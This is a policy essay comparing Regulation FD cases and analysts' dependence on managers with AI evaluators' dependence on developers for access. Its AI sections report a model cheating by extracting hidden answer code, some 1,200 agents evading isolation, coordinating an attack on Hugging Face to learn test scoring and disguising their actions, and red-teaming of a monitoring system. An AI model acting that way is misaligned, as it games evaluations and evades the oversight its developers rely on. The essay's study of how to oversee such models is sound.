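This is evidence from inside the company of the walk-down that Ke and Yu had inferred from forecasts. The analysts' accuracy barely improved, because nine of the 11 had forecast the right figure or higher and Caine talked them down to one that Raytheon could beat. He also seems to have called every analyst he could reach, whatever they thought of the company. Chen and Matsumoto's test compares favourable and critical analysts, so it would not have detected a hint that nearly all of them received.

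One of the analysts told colleagues in sales about the lower forecast, and they e-mailed clients that the stock was "at risk". Those clients sold more than 2 million shares that day, and one class of Raytheon's shares fell by about 6%. The analyst had also mentioned a possible claim against Raytheon, based on public information, so Caine's call may not explain the whole fall. Raytheon and Caine promised to obey the rule but paid no penalty, and one commissioner dissented for that reason.

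Motorola told the public in February 2001 that "significant weakness" in orders would make it miss its sales forecast. Analysts lowered their estimates, but the company's head of investor relations thought they were still too high. He called about 15 analysts and told at least ten that by "significant" Motorola meant 25% or more. According to the SEC (2002), one analyst then cut his revenue forecast for the phone division from $2.83 billion to $2.33 billion. Motorola's shares fell from $17.70 to $15.00 over the week of the calls.

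A company lawyer had approved the calls because he or she believed "significant" already meant "very large". The SEC replied that if analysts had understood the word that way, Motorola would not have needed to call them to explain it. The SEC accepted that Motorola had sought legal advice in good faith and took no further action, but warned that it would be less likely to accept the same excuse again. The head of investor relations testified that Motorola had long thought it was analysts' job to pass its information on to the public, an arrangement that Regulation FD had ended five months before his calls.

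The Siebel Systems case was closer to an accident. Its chief executive, Tom Siebel, spoke at a conference without knowing that his talk was not being webcast. IT World Canada reported that his head of investor relations knew but did not tell him. The company paid $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Disclosure Charges Settled*, and like the others neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

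### The judge who ruled against the SEC

The SEC brought cases against the drug maker Schering-Plough in 2003 and the engineering company Flowserve in 2005. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted five actions up to March 2005 that involved sell-side analysts, three that involved a few institutional investors and two that involved investor conferences. The companies had settled, so no judge had yet interpreted the rule.

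Siebel Systems was the first company to contest a case brought under the rule. In June 2004 the SEC accused it of breaking the undertaking it had given in 2002. On 30 April 2003 its finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, spoke privately with the fund manager Alliance Capital and then at an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. Two Alliance managers who heard him bought 114,200 shares, although their funds had not held the stock for about a year. The share price rose 8%. A Morgan Stanley trader told a client that Goldman's "body language was positive".

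On 1 September 2005, Judge Daniels dismissed *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc* (2005) before trial. He assumed that Goldman had said everything the SEC alleged, and compared those statements with what Tom Siebel had told the public the same month. A company's "pipeline" is the sales it is still negotiating.

| Goldman in private | The company in public |
|---|---|
| There were some $5 million deals in the pipeline | It would probably see some deals above $5 million |
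| New deals were coming in | New customers would supply 45% to 55% of each quarter's business |
| The pipeline was "growing" or "building" | Licence revenue would rise, a forecast based partly on the pipeline |
| Activity was "good" or "better" | Revenue would be higher than in the previous quarter |

The SEC argued that Goldman had spoken of the $5 million deals in the present tense, whereas Tom Siebel had only said that he "suspected" there would be some. The judge thought that such close reading would force managers to become "linguistic experts". A private statement did not break the rule if it conveyed the same important information as a public one, and managers were free to describe public facts in optimistic or pessimistic terms. The judge accepted that the listeners' purchases were relevant, but held that trading alone could not prove the information was material.

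The judge's reasoning is weakest on new business. Some deals had slipped from the first quarter into the second, and analysts had repeatedly asked how much of the forecast increase came from them. According to the SEC, Tom Siebel would not answer. Goldman's remark that new deals were coming in suggested that the increase did not come only from delayed deals. The judge pointed to the public figure for new customers, but deals with new customers can slip too. Still, Goldman had given no sales or earnings figures, and the public forecast already showed an increase.

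The ruling would not protect the finance chief in the earlier example, who told analyst C, "I'd be careful with that one." His company had published nothing to suggest a shortfall, so he was doing more than describing public facts. But the ruling made cases about tone and emphasis much harder to win, and the SEC brought no further Regulation FD case for four years.

### What happened to analysts' reports

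This let researchers see what managers did when the threat of enforcement weakened. Ali and colleagues, in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, examined 3,065 stocks on each of the 505 trading days from September 2004 to August 2006, one year before and one year after the ruling. They adapted Gintschel and Markov's method of measuring how far share prices move when analysts publish.

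To exclude reactions to company news, Ali and colleagues left out reports that analysts published within two days of an earnings announcement, a public forecast or a Form 8-K. They then compared price movements on days within one trading day of the remaining reports with movements on days that had neither reports nor company news.

| Average daily price movement | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
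|---|---|---|
| Day without reports or company news | 1.45% | 1.47% |
| Day near an analyst's report | 1.49% | 1.60% |
| Difference | 0.04 points | 0.13 points |

On a $40 share, the extra movement rose from about 1.6 cents to 5.2 cents, an increase of 0.09 percentage points. This would be hard to notice in any one share, but it was far larger than chance would explain across 1.5 million observations. Company announcements, by comparison, added 0.76 percentage points. The increase after the ruling was not detectable in the first month but was statistically significant within two.

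Ali and colleagues repeated the test with two invented ruling dates, in January 2005 and May 2006, and found no significant change at either, so a steady trend cannot explain the result. They also found no increase among about 190 foreign companies that Regulation FD exempts. These companies are an imperfect comparison, because their shares were already moving differently from American shares for reasons unrelated to analysts. After September 2005, the foreign shares became more volatile even on days with no news, while American shares hardly did.

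### Reports that mentioned a meeting

If managers were saying more in private, the increase in price movement should be largest for reports by analysts who had recently met them. Ali and colleagues searched analysts' reports for mentions of a meeting, visit or tour, and found them in about 2% of the sample. Price movement increased by 0.20 points for these reports, 0.12 points more than for other reports.

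But these reports started from a very low base. Before the ruling, prices moved 0.19 points less on days near a report that mentioned a meeting than on days without any report. Afterwards they moved 0.01 points more, so the days near these reports went from unusually quiet to ordinary.

Ali and colleagues suggest that before the ruling, managers who had revealed something discouraged analysts from mentioning the meeting, so the reports that did mention one contained little news. They suggest that managers worried less about such mentions after the ruling. This is plausible, but it weakens the evidence that managers disclosed more. If analysts had only become more open about which meetings had been useful, the measured increase would appear even if managers told them the same things as before.

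Two other comparisons avoid this problem. The increase was 0.17 points greater for reports issued in the three days before a company filed a Form 8-K under Regulation FD, which may contain information the analyst heard before the filing. It was 0.04 points smaller at companies that regularly published earnings forecasts and had less need of private hints, although that difference was only weakly significant.

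The additional information seems to have been mostly good news. When two or more analysts raised their forecasts from below the consensus to above it, prices rose more than they had before the ruling. The price reaction to forecast cuts did not change significantly. Managers have a reason to be optimistic in private, since investors can sue over optimistic public statements that turn out to be wrong. In the Raytheon and Motorola cases, by contrast, managers were trying to push forecasts down. Ali and colleagues also cite work by Allee and others, who found that short-term institutional investors traded more profitably after the ruling and got better at selling before bad news.

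### Why the effect faded

The SEC resumed enforcing Regulation FD in September 2009 with a case against a company's finance chief. In March 2010 it acted against the printing equipment maker Presstek and its chief executive, and in October against Office Depot, whose staff had made a series of one-to-one calls to analysts.

Ali and colleagues extended their data to the end of 2019. Between the ruling and the first new case, the extra price movement around analysts' reports was 0.19 points higher than in the year before the ruling, and after that the difference was zero. The extra movement was higher than before the ruling in each of the four years without enforcement, lower in the fifth, and about the same from the sixth onwards. It looks very much as if managers were responding to the SEC.

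The financial crisis fits the dates almost as well. It began in 2007, and markets had calmed considerably by 2010. On days without news, share prices moved 0.71 points more between the ruling and September 2009 than they had before it. Nervous investors may react more strongly to an analyst's report even if it contains nothing from managers. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that wider economic events make the longer period hard to interpret, and they compared American companies with exempt foreign ones only for the first two years. Repeating that comparison through the crisis would help separate the two explanations.

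In October 2009 federal prosecutors charged the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam with insider trading, using wiretapped calls as evidence. His case, like the SEC's new cases, may have made managers and analysts more guarded on the telephone that autumn.

The crisis cannot explain the increase in the first year after the ruling, because that year ended in August 2006, before the crisis began. So the evidence that managers spoke more freely when the SEC lost is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that they stopped because the SEC resumed enforcement.

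### What the lawyers thought

In June and July 2020, Ali and colleagues also sent a survey to 307 lawyers who had written about Regulation FD, asking how the ruling might have had this effect. Of the 76 replies, 60 were usable, and three-quarters of those came from law firm partners. The lawyers rated five explanations from 0 (not at all likely) to 4 (extremely likely).

| Explanation for more informative reports | Average rating |
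|---|---|
| Managers unintentionally conveyed more by implication | 1.4 |
| Managers intentionally conveyed more by implication | 0.9 |
| Managers unintentionally said more outright | 0.8 |
| Something else | 0.7 |
| Managers intentionally said more outright | 0.5 |

The lawyers thought the most likely explanation was that managers had relaxed and let more show in their tone or manner, but they rated even that well below the middle of the scale. The lawyers were told that reports had become more informative and asked only why, so their answers are not evidence that the reports had changed. They were also recalling a ruling from 15 years earlier.

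The three partners who gave interviews were more definite. One said that since the ruling their advice to clients had been to "kind of relax". Another insisted that managers still had to say the same thing in substance in private as in public, and should not give out different numbers. The second partner's view is close to the line Judge Daniels drew.

### AT&T's calls to 20 firms

In March 2016 AT&T learned that a steep fall in smartphone sales would leave its revenue below analysts' forecasts for the third quarter in a row. The SEC (2022) alleged that three investor relations executives then called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them AT&T's internal sales figures. The company's documents listed smartphone sales and revenue among the subjects that investors would generally consider material. The analysts cut their forecasts, and in April AT&T reported revenue slightly above the new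 consensus.

The SEC sued AT&T in March 2021, accusing it of trying to "walk the analysts down", and AT&T contested the charge (Parrino, Dye et al., 2021). The case closely resembled the one against Raytheon 15 years earlier but was larger.

In September 2022 Judge Engelmayer refused to decide the AT&T case for either side without a trial. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *AT&T and SEC Settle Regulation FD Enforcement Action After SDNY Denies Summary*, calls his opinion one of the few contested rulings on the rule in more than 20 years. He rejected AT&T's arguments that the rule itself was unlawful. But a jury could have cleared the three executives by finding that they neither knew nor were reckless in not knowing that the information was material and nonpublic. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Regulation FD Matter with AT&T and Investment Relations Executives* explains that AT&T's liability depended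 on the same question.

The case settled without a trial in December 2022, more than six years after the calls. AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, then the largest penalty in any Regulation FD case, and the three executives agreed to pay $25,000 each. None of them admitted the allegations.

When the SEC alleged that managers had used figures to steer forecasts, it reached settlements or, in Motorola's case, issued a public reprimand. The case it lost, against Siebel Systems, rested on adjectives and general impressions. Since that ruling, managers have had more legal room to help a favoured analyst through tone of voice than through figures, and analysts who know a manager well will learn more from his tone than those who don't.

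### Proposals in 2026

Paul Atkins, one of the commissioners behind the Motorola report, now chairs the SEC and wants to reduce what companies must publish. In May 2026 the agency proposed letting them file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. Atkins wrote in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that the proposal would not affect earnings calls, which companies schedule as they like.

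If a company dropped its quarterly reports and calls, Regulation FD would apply as before, but analysts might depend more on its managers. If its sales began to fall in January, the company might have no scheduled occasion to tell the public until the summer. For those extra months, an analyst would have fewer published figures to work from, and any detail that a manager could lawfully mention would be worth more to her. Many investors would probably press companies to keep their quarterly calls, and less would change at those that did.

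In July, in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins also spoke favourably of letting companies leave required items out of their filings if they were not material. He argued that long reports bury investors in trivia. But if a company left a detail out of its annual report as immaterial, its managers could share that detail with analysts of their choice. Atkins did not propose changing Regulation FD itself in either statement.

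### Managers who stop talking

All of these cases concerned managers who allegedly told analysts or investors too much. The rule gives the SEC no way to bring a case against a manager for refusing to speak to a critic because, as Judge Daniels wrote, it "deals exclusively with the disclosure of material information".

If an analyst downgrades a company, its finance chief can stop returning her calls while still talking to other analysts. He breaks no rule as long as he tells them only minor details, however useful they find them. If he gave them important news, the company would have to publish it, but he still would not have to call her back. This is why the company that Soltes studied could adopt a policy of not travelling with analysts who rated it unfavourably.

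Analysts have more protection against their own employers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required regulators to bar brokers from retaliating against an analyst whose negative report might cost the firm investment banking business. That provision does not apply to the companies analysts cover. It might not have helped Marvin Roffman either, since Trump had threatened his firm with a lawsuit, not the loss of banking fees.

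A ban on company retaliation would be hard to enforce. Managers cannot speak to every analyst who calls, and a finance chief who ignores D could say that she works for a small broker or asks for information that is already in the accounts. The SEC would have to prove his motive, and it wrote Regulation FD partly to avoid having to do that.

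## 2023 to 2026: AI evaluators who depend on developers

Companies that build advanced AI models can shut out a critical evaluator, just as a finance chief can stop returning a critical analyst's calls. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, decide which outsiders may test their models before release or question their staff. The best known of these outsiders is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that became independent in 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government.

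### What evaluators need

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, just as any analyst can read a company's published accounts. But if a released model refuses to write a computer virus, an evaluator can't tell whether it could have written one. Finding out requires a version without the usual safeguards, ideally before the developer decides whether to release the model. Evaluators also benefit from seeing the chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem, because these may show that it planned to cheat.

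For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chains of thought. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) also saw an unredacted copy and a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff, and interviewed key employees. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants still more access when it investigates an incident, so that it can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

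Few evaluators get this much. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, found that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, chains of thought or even basic documentation, and that access depended on the developer's discretion. Evaluators are also often short of time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

### Payment and confidentiality

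METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it refuses any that employees of the leading developers make or direct. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes, one of METR's leaders, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

METR accepts free computing credits, and used about $400,000 worth from OpenAI in one investigation in 2026. It had recently raised around $71 million in commitments, so it could probably have paid for the credits itself, but donations could not have bought it access to an unreleased model.

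Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market price for its work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. These rules stop a developer from buying a favorable report, but a developer that disliked an honest one could still hire another evaluator next time.

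Evaluators also promise to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who may know what. These promises affect published reports because the best evidence about a model is often confidential. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

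### Who approves the report

METR's 2026 publications show how much the terms can vary.

| METR publication | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review the text and refuse approval |
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March | Withdraw without explanation, or redact its private information, but not veto the report |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August | Redact private information, but not the general scope and terms of the investigation |

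In June, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also accepted some redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but its account of shading is more candid than what researchers could get from analysts' published forecasts, and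 it comes from an evaluator that takes no fees.

### Critical findings from evaluators with access

METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither estimate.

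The report also concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it, much as an analyst might rely on a manager telling her that her figures looked about right.

METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was harsher. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them.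 Agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators' first two reports to the company pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, although their private report had contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the quotations it had to leave out. It admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how it drafted the report and handled redactions.

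METR kept working with both companies after these reports. METR lists a study from October 2026 in which two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new weaknesses. The same month, Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with it. But METR may be unusual. Mayew found that prestigious analysts could downgrade a company and still get to ask questions, while other analysts who did so spoke less. Both developers were also under public pressure that autumn, and dropping their best-known critic would have looked bad.

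A developer can end access quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's use of Claude, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, a Greek report based on American coverage. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. It still allowed OpenAI access for safety evaluation, so this was a commercial dispute rather than a punishment for criticism.

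Employees who talk to evaluators may be at greater risk than the evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Employees who believe him will probably say less to the next evaluator, even if he is wrong about the reason.

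### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that the accord is voluntary. The one-page accord does not specify who chooses the evaluator or what the evaluator may publish.

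The companies and evaluators had to settle this in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Ten days later, Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

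| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

Evaluators at the upper two levels may publicly challenge redactions. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, but withheld customer data and the model's architecture. It thus seems to have kept most of Amodei's promise for one evaluator.

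The first level is closer to what analysts faced before Regulation FD. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review. An evaluator that wants these has a reason to write a review that pleases Anthropic, even if Anthropic only intends to check that the evaluator is competent and can keep secrets.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose than one contract. In a public letter that more than 200 researchers signed, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

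On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six would spend four months at OpenAI. METR would examine one large training run, a narrower project than the survey it had proposed. Transluce would have six weeks and could not publish results about models that OpenAI used only internally. None of the four would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments.

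Some of Apollo's terms are good, however. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### How far the comparison with analysts holds

Analysts and AI evaluators both need private information from the companies they judge, and those companies can usually exclude a critic without breaking the law. But exclusion hurts an evaluator more. An analyst whom managers ignore can still read the accounts, talk to suppliers and publish a forecast, as Michael Mayo did. An evaluator without access to an unreleased model cannot test it until the developer releases it, and may then be able to test only the version with safeguards.

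Evaluators also use private information differently from analysts. Analysts passed it to clients, who traded on it at other investors' expense. The SEC's first reason for Regulation FD was to prevent this. The public generally benefits if METR learns about a dangerous model before everyone else. The SEC's second reason, that dependence would lead analysts to shade their work, also applies to evaluators. The SEC's evidence of this among analysts was much thinner than what METR has since said about itself.

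One evaluator's bias also has more effect when there are fewer evaluators. Twenty-one analysts followed the average company in Ke and Yu's annual sample, while OpenAI chose four outside assessors and gave each a different task. Suppose every evaluator thinks that a model has a 6% chance of causing a serious incident, but one reports 3% to please the developer. With 21 evaluators the average falls only to 5.9%, but with three it falls to 5%. Readers can also spot an outlier more easily among 21 reports than among three. If only one evaluator has examined a question, readers have nothing to compare its answer with.

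Because there are few evaluators, each also has some bargaining power, whereas a finance chief could ignore one analyst and still have twenty others to talk to. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company invites outside experts partly to build trust in its own testing. If it replaced METR with an unknown firm after a bad report, it would gain less trust. A new evaluator without a reputation would not have this bargaining power.

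The largest difference is that reported profits show within months how accurate an analyst's forecast was, while most risk judgements never get such a test. In the example above, if the developer releases the model, one estimate implies a 97% chance that nothing goes wrong and the other implies 94%. A release without an incident favours the lower risk estimate by only 1.03 to 1. About 73 similar models would have to be released without an incident before the evidence favoured that estimate by ten to one.

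Incidents can also be hard to interpret. In June, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed smaller incidents, because this suggested that it would catch more serious misbehaviour, such as a model systematically seeking power. Twelve days later, agents began to build the message board from which they attacked Hugging Face. But METR had been writing about worse tendencies than cheating on a test, had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and had not tested the unreleased model that also took part. METR's critics and defenders could both cite the episode in their favour, which they could not do with a missed earnings forecast.

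Some of an evaluator's work can be checked. If a second evaluator has the same model and knows how the first one ran the test, it can try to reproduce a finding that the model cheats. This would not settle how likely a disaster is, but a comparison like Chen and Matsumoto's might be possible for narrow, factual claims.

Like the analysts who covered banks that might one day hire them, evaluators may also want jobs at the companies they judge. Barnes wrote that rising pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing payment from developers does not remove this incentive, because the incentive depends on what an evaluator's employees expect to earn later.

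### Giving every evaluator the same information

A copy of Regulation FD would require a developer that gave important private information to one evaluator to publish it. Publication would be dangerous when the model lacks safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted beyond the limits of cyber tests run by two outside partners. Regulation FD also exempts disclosures to anyone who promises confidentiality, as evaluators routinely do, so a copy of the rule would hardly affect them.

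Under a narrower rule covering documents, a developer that showed one evaluator its test results, incident reports or descriptions of safeguards would have to offer them to every qualified evaluator on the same terms. In Lim's model, an analyst gains nothing from bias if managers give her the same information whatever she writes. The finance evidence is somewhat encouraging, since Chen and Matsumoto could no longer detect favourable analysts' advantage after Regulation Fair Disclosure.

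But managers still chose whom to call and meet after Regulation FD, and analysts whose firms hosted conferences still seemed to benefit from that access. A developer could likewise send every evaluator the same documents and save its engineers' time for the evaluators it liked. OpenAI's staff spent a good deal of time collecting data for METR's August investigation, and a standard package of documents would not have replaced that help. A developer might also write less down if it had to share every document widely, as opponents of Regulation FD feared companies would.

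### A legal right of access

Analysts never had a legal right to an answer from managers, so finance offers no direct test of this remedy. But Regulation FD left managers free to refuse to speak to critics, which shows why such a right might help.

The European Union has given its regulator such a right. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. METR could use this power only if the office appointed it as an expert. It already has a contract to advise the office on assessing loss of control.

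The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for outside assessors in certain circumstances. It asks for "appropriate" access without making clear what that means, so *Expanding External Access* proposes defined levels of access. Experience with Regulation FD suggests that the vagueness matters. Courts had spent decades working out what "material" meant, and the SEC still lost its case against Siebel Systems over small differences in wording. A developer could argue for months about whether "appropriate" access includes chains of thought.

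The terms also need to be clear before an evaluator arrives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance on which systems, information and staff the evaluator can access, so that a developer cannot narrow that access once the evaluator finds something worrying. The White House accord contains no such terms and sets no penalty for a developer that has a dispute with its evaluator during a review.

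Access would not be enough by itself. Credit rating agencies kept their access under Regulation FD, but the companies they rated still paid them. A right of access that is enforced only occasionally might also have little effect, since analysts' reports seem to have become more informative when the SEC stopped bringing cases after losing one in 2005.

### Evaluators whom the developer does not choose

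If somebody else picked the evaluator, a developer could not replace it for being critical. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists proposals for regulators to keep a register of auditors and rotate them, and for public or pooled funds to pay the auditors. Such a system would have prevented Anthropic from choosing a business partner as its evaluator.

The nearest test in finance is the Global Settlement, which cut the link between analysts' pay and their banks' deals. Favouritism towards banking clients fell at the large firms that settled and changed little at the others, which is fairly good evidence that changing who controls an evaluator's income can change its judgements. But the settlement dealt with pressure from analysts' own employers, and did nothing to make the companies they covered talk to them.

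Rotation also has a drawback. In Soltes's log, managers appeared to speak more to analysts who had covered the company for longer, and experienced evaluators probably know better what to ask for. METR's investigators noticed that their first sets of transcripts were incomplete, but a team on its first assignment might have accepted them. Longer assignments, perhaps of three years, would preserve some of this knowledge without letting the developer decide whether to renew them.

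Whoever chooses evaluators must also have something to offer developers or some power over them. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could still decide whether to take the tests and whether to share the results with the institute. The evaluator therefore still depended on developers, even though a government had chosen it.

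### A public log of requests and refusals

Cohen and colleagues could not prove that managers had turned critics away on earnings calls, because nobody would give them the list of who had asked to speak. A public log of what AI evaluators asked for, when they asked and what they received would provide that kind of record. At the company Soltes studied, one assistant kept a private log of contacts with analysts for a year, so keeping a log like this need not take much work.

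*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without saying who carried them out. Any of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn after an unwelcome private finding, and readers would not have learned that it had taken part. A log would have made its withdrawal public.

Some publications already include parts of such a log. METR's reports begin by stating whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it compared the public version with the unredacted one and assessed the company's reasons for the redactions. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers be open about limits on access.

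With so few evaluators, though, readers could rarely use a log to prove favouritism statistically. Suppose a developer refuses two of ten requests from a friendly evaluator and five of ten from a critical one. If refusals had nothing to do with friendliness, a split at least this uneven would happen about 35% of the time. Readers would have to look at the individual refusals and ask, for example, why one evaluator could see the transcripts and another could not.

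The log would also miss requests that evaluators decided not to make. METR has said it let some redactions pass to protect working relationships, and an evaluator with the same worry might settle a refusal informally and record nothing. Requiring the developer to file the log, and letting the evaluator correct it, would reduce this problem. A log would still be easy to keep compared with the other remedies, and it would give researchers evidence that they never had about analysts.

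### Protection for good-faith testers

Some evaluators test models that are on sale without any agreement with the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing access or receiving legal threats. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for a "safe harbour" for independent testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares this safe harbour with the protection that outside computer security testers already have.

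The closest case in finance is that of Marvin Roffman, who lost his job after a threat to sue his employer. A safe harbour would help testers in a similar position and might increase the number of evaluators who do not need a developer's favour. Having more of these evaluators would make it easier to notice when a favoured evaluator's findings were unusually positive.

It would not give anyone access to a chain of thought or an unreleased model, and it would not protect employees like Balesni. The evaluators' letter asked for protection from retaliation as well as access. US law protects analysts from retaliation by their own firms but not by the companies they judge. A useful rule for AI would have to bind developers, and it would be hard to prove why a developer had declined to renew an agreement. Fixed-length agreements, or evaluators chosen by someone other than the developer, would avoid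 some disputes about motive.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

METR and others have good reasons to prefer cooperation to compulsion, at least for now. In August 2026 OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually generous use of its models to analyse them, and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps. No American law required any of this. A company ordered to cooperate under threat of fines would probably have had lawyers check each document first, and might have argued that the order didn't cover the second and third visits.

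Regulation FD offers some support for this argument. After it took effect, managers became more careful in private, and most sell-side analysts surveyed thought the quality of their information had fallen. A developer that feared punishment for what evaluators found might tell its staff to keep conversations short.

METR also thinks the methods need more experimentation before anyone formalises them. It wrote in June that trying out evaluations without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship" was valuable, but that the public should not rely on such evaluations for accountability. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it was very hard to ensure that test results generalised much beyond the settings tested. A law that locked in today's tests could leave evaluators measuring the wrong things for years, while developers claimed to have passed.

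Mandatory disclosure could also reduce testing, because a developer that must hand over every record of a dangerous test has a reason to run fewer. METR's worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in is therefore not purely self-interested, though it also influenced what METR published.

But companies cooperate most when it suits them. After the Siebel ruling, managers seem to have given analysts extra information that was mostly good news. AI evaluators could face the same imbalance, since developers might readily share evidence that supports their safety claims and be slow to answer questions about anything else.

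Evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Anthropic gave METR access that regulators might have struggled to obtain, though no law required it to. OpenAI made a similar promise but nine weeks later signed much narrower agreements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers control the terms whether they give evaluators access or pay for their work, and that getting used to such terms will narrow the purpose of evaluations.

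A law could also set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more access voluntarily. It could, for example, require them to name their evaluators, record refusals and let evaluators publish conclusions without approval. Some developers might then offer only the minimum. The EU now has both compulsory powers and voluntary agreements, so it should become possible to see whether developers show the AI Office less than they show evaluators they chose themselves.
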